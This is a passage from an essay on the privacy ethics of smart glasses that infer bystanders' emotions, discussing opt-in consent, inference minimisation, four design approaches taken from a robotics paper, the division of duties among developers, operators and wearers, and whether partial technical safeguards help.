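These signals work only if manufacturers agree to obey them, and an opt-out doesn't protect people who don't know there is anything to refuse. For emotion inference, an opt-in default makes more sense, so that the glasses read the feelings only of people who have signalled that they agree. Opt-in would be impractical for photography, because every street scene contains strangers, but little would be lost by requiring it for emotion inference, because very few tasks require the moods of everyone in the street. Even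 with good technology, consent is a poor safeguard at work, because a colleague might feel unable to say no to a boss.

### Inference minimisation and four approaches for robots

The preference for early safeguards leads to a general norm called inference minimisation, which means drawing no conclusion about a person that the task doesn't need. It extends the idea of collecting as little data as possible, which isn't enough on its own. Ana's glasses may need video to help her find her way, and the software can infer Ben's mood from the same video.

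Under this norm, a handover note needs no information about anyone's feelings, and a theatre that wants to know whether a joke worked needs only a total for the audience. But a company can define the task broadly. If the assistant's job is "helping Ana manage her relationships", it arguably needs to know how everyone feels all the time. The norm therefore works only if the task is defined by what Ana asked for rather than by how the company markets the product.

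Bryant and Howard's *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions* offers four approaches for robots that could also guide the design of wearables. The ratings come from the paper, and the examples apply each approach to Ben.

| Approach | What it would mean for Ben | Rated risk of invading privacy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical non-use | The glasses never analyse his expression | Low | Gives up useful applications |
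| Visible cue perception | They may report "frowning" but not "anxious" | Low | People may treat the frown as proof of a mood |
| Necessary informed consent | They analyse him only after he explicitly agrees | Low | Hard to manage as people come and go |
| Contextual appropriateness | Built-in rules allow it in some settings and not in others | Medium | Still more an aspiration than a working method |

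Two roboticists assigned these ratings by judgment, not measurement, and the ratings mostly concern people who interact with a robot directly. Consent has a low rating because the robot can ask the person it is interacting with. Glasses can't ask fifty passing strangers, so the rating wouldn't apply to glasses.

Reporting visible cues seems the best compromise for the lunch table. "Ben is frowning" tells a blind or autistic user about a cue they might miss and lets them ask Ben what's wrong, without making a claim about his feelings that the evidence doesn't support. But the glasses still have to analyse his face, and a manager who reads "Ben frowned throughout lunch" will conclude that he was unhappy, so limits on memory and sharing are still necessary.

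### Who should do what

Each duty should go to whoever can carry it out. Developers control the default settings, the filters, the memory and the light, so they should make those safe before the sale and publish error rates for strangers as well as for users. An organisation that operates the system, such as an employer or a care home, knows who will be in the room, so it should decide where to switch emotion sensing off, tell people about it, restrict who sees the results and deal with objections. Private wearers can do less, but the EDPB says telling people about the glasses is part of respecting their privacy.

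A developer weakens the protection when it passes its own duties down this chain. Google makes wearers promise to get people's permission before recording them, to keep the camera off in sensitive places and to leave the light uncovered. It can switch off the glasses of wearers who don't comply, but it usually couldn't tell whether Ben had given permission.

Google's rules for app developers should be easier to enforce, because Google can inspect an app before offering it for download. Google Play forbids apps from changing how the light behaves or using the camera for real-time facial identification or livestreaming to social media. Pogorelec's list of these bans doesn't include inferring bystanders' emotions. Banning that too would be a simple way to protect people, with an exception for accessibility apps that describe visible expressions.

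Common standards would help too, since a signal is useful only if people recognise it on any brand. The EDPB (2026) encourages the industry to develop them and to teach the public to recognise when glasses are in use and what happens to the data. If manufacturers agree on signals for recording, they could agree on one for emotion inference at the same time.

### Is partial protection worth having?

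Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that technical fixes leave key privacy harms in place, because the inference itself can harm people, as can a leak. For example, an employer could encrypt its workers' mood scores and still use them to decide whom to promote. About a third of the papers they reviewed treated privacy as data security, and only one included a study with the people whose emotions the system would read. They want developers to consult those people, and to consider designing against emotion recognition or refusing to build it.

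One reply is that partial protection still prevents harm, and Chowdhary and colleagues accept that these methods could be part of a broader plan. Several imperfect safeguards can add up. If a voice filter lets through 10 of 200 bystander utterances a day, a memory rule discards 90% of the resulting labels, and a message check stops 90% of the rest, about one label gets out every ten days. This assumes that each leftover label would otherwise reach someone and that the safeguards fail independently, which they often won't. For example, "I'd go easy on Ben" could get past both the memory rule and the message check because it contains no emotion word.

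A stronger objection is that safeguards can make a doubtful product respectable. If they cut leaks per device by 90% but ten times as many people use the product as a result, the total number of leaks stays the same, and ten times as many bystanders have software judging their feelings. Whether partial protection helps therefore depends on what would happen without it. Companies are selling millions of pairs of camera glasses anyway, so removing the pulse signal from their video or redacting faces is a clear gain. But if managers would buy a workplace mood monitor only because a vendor had made it "private", it would be better not to build it.
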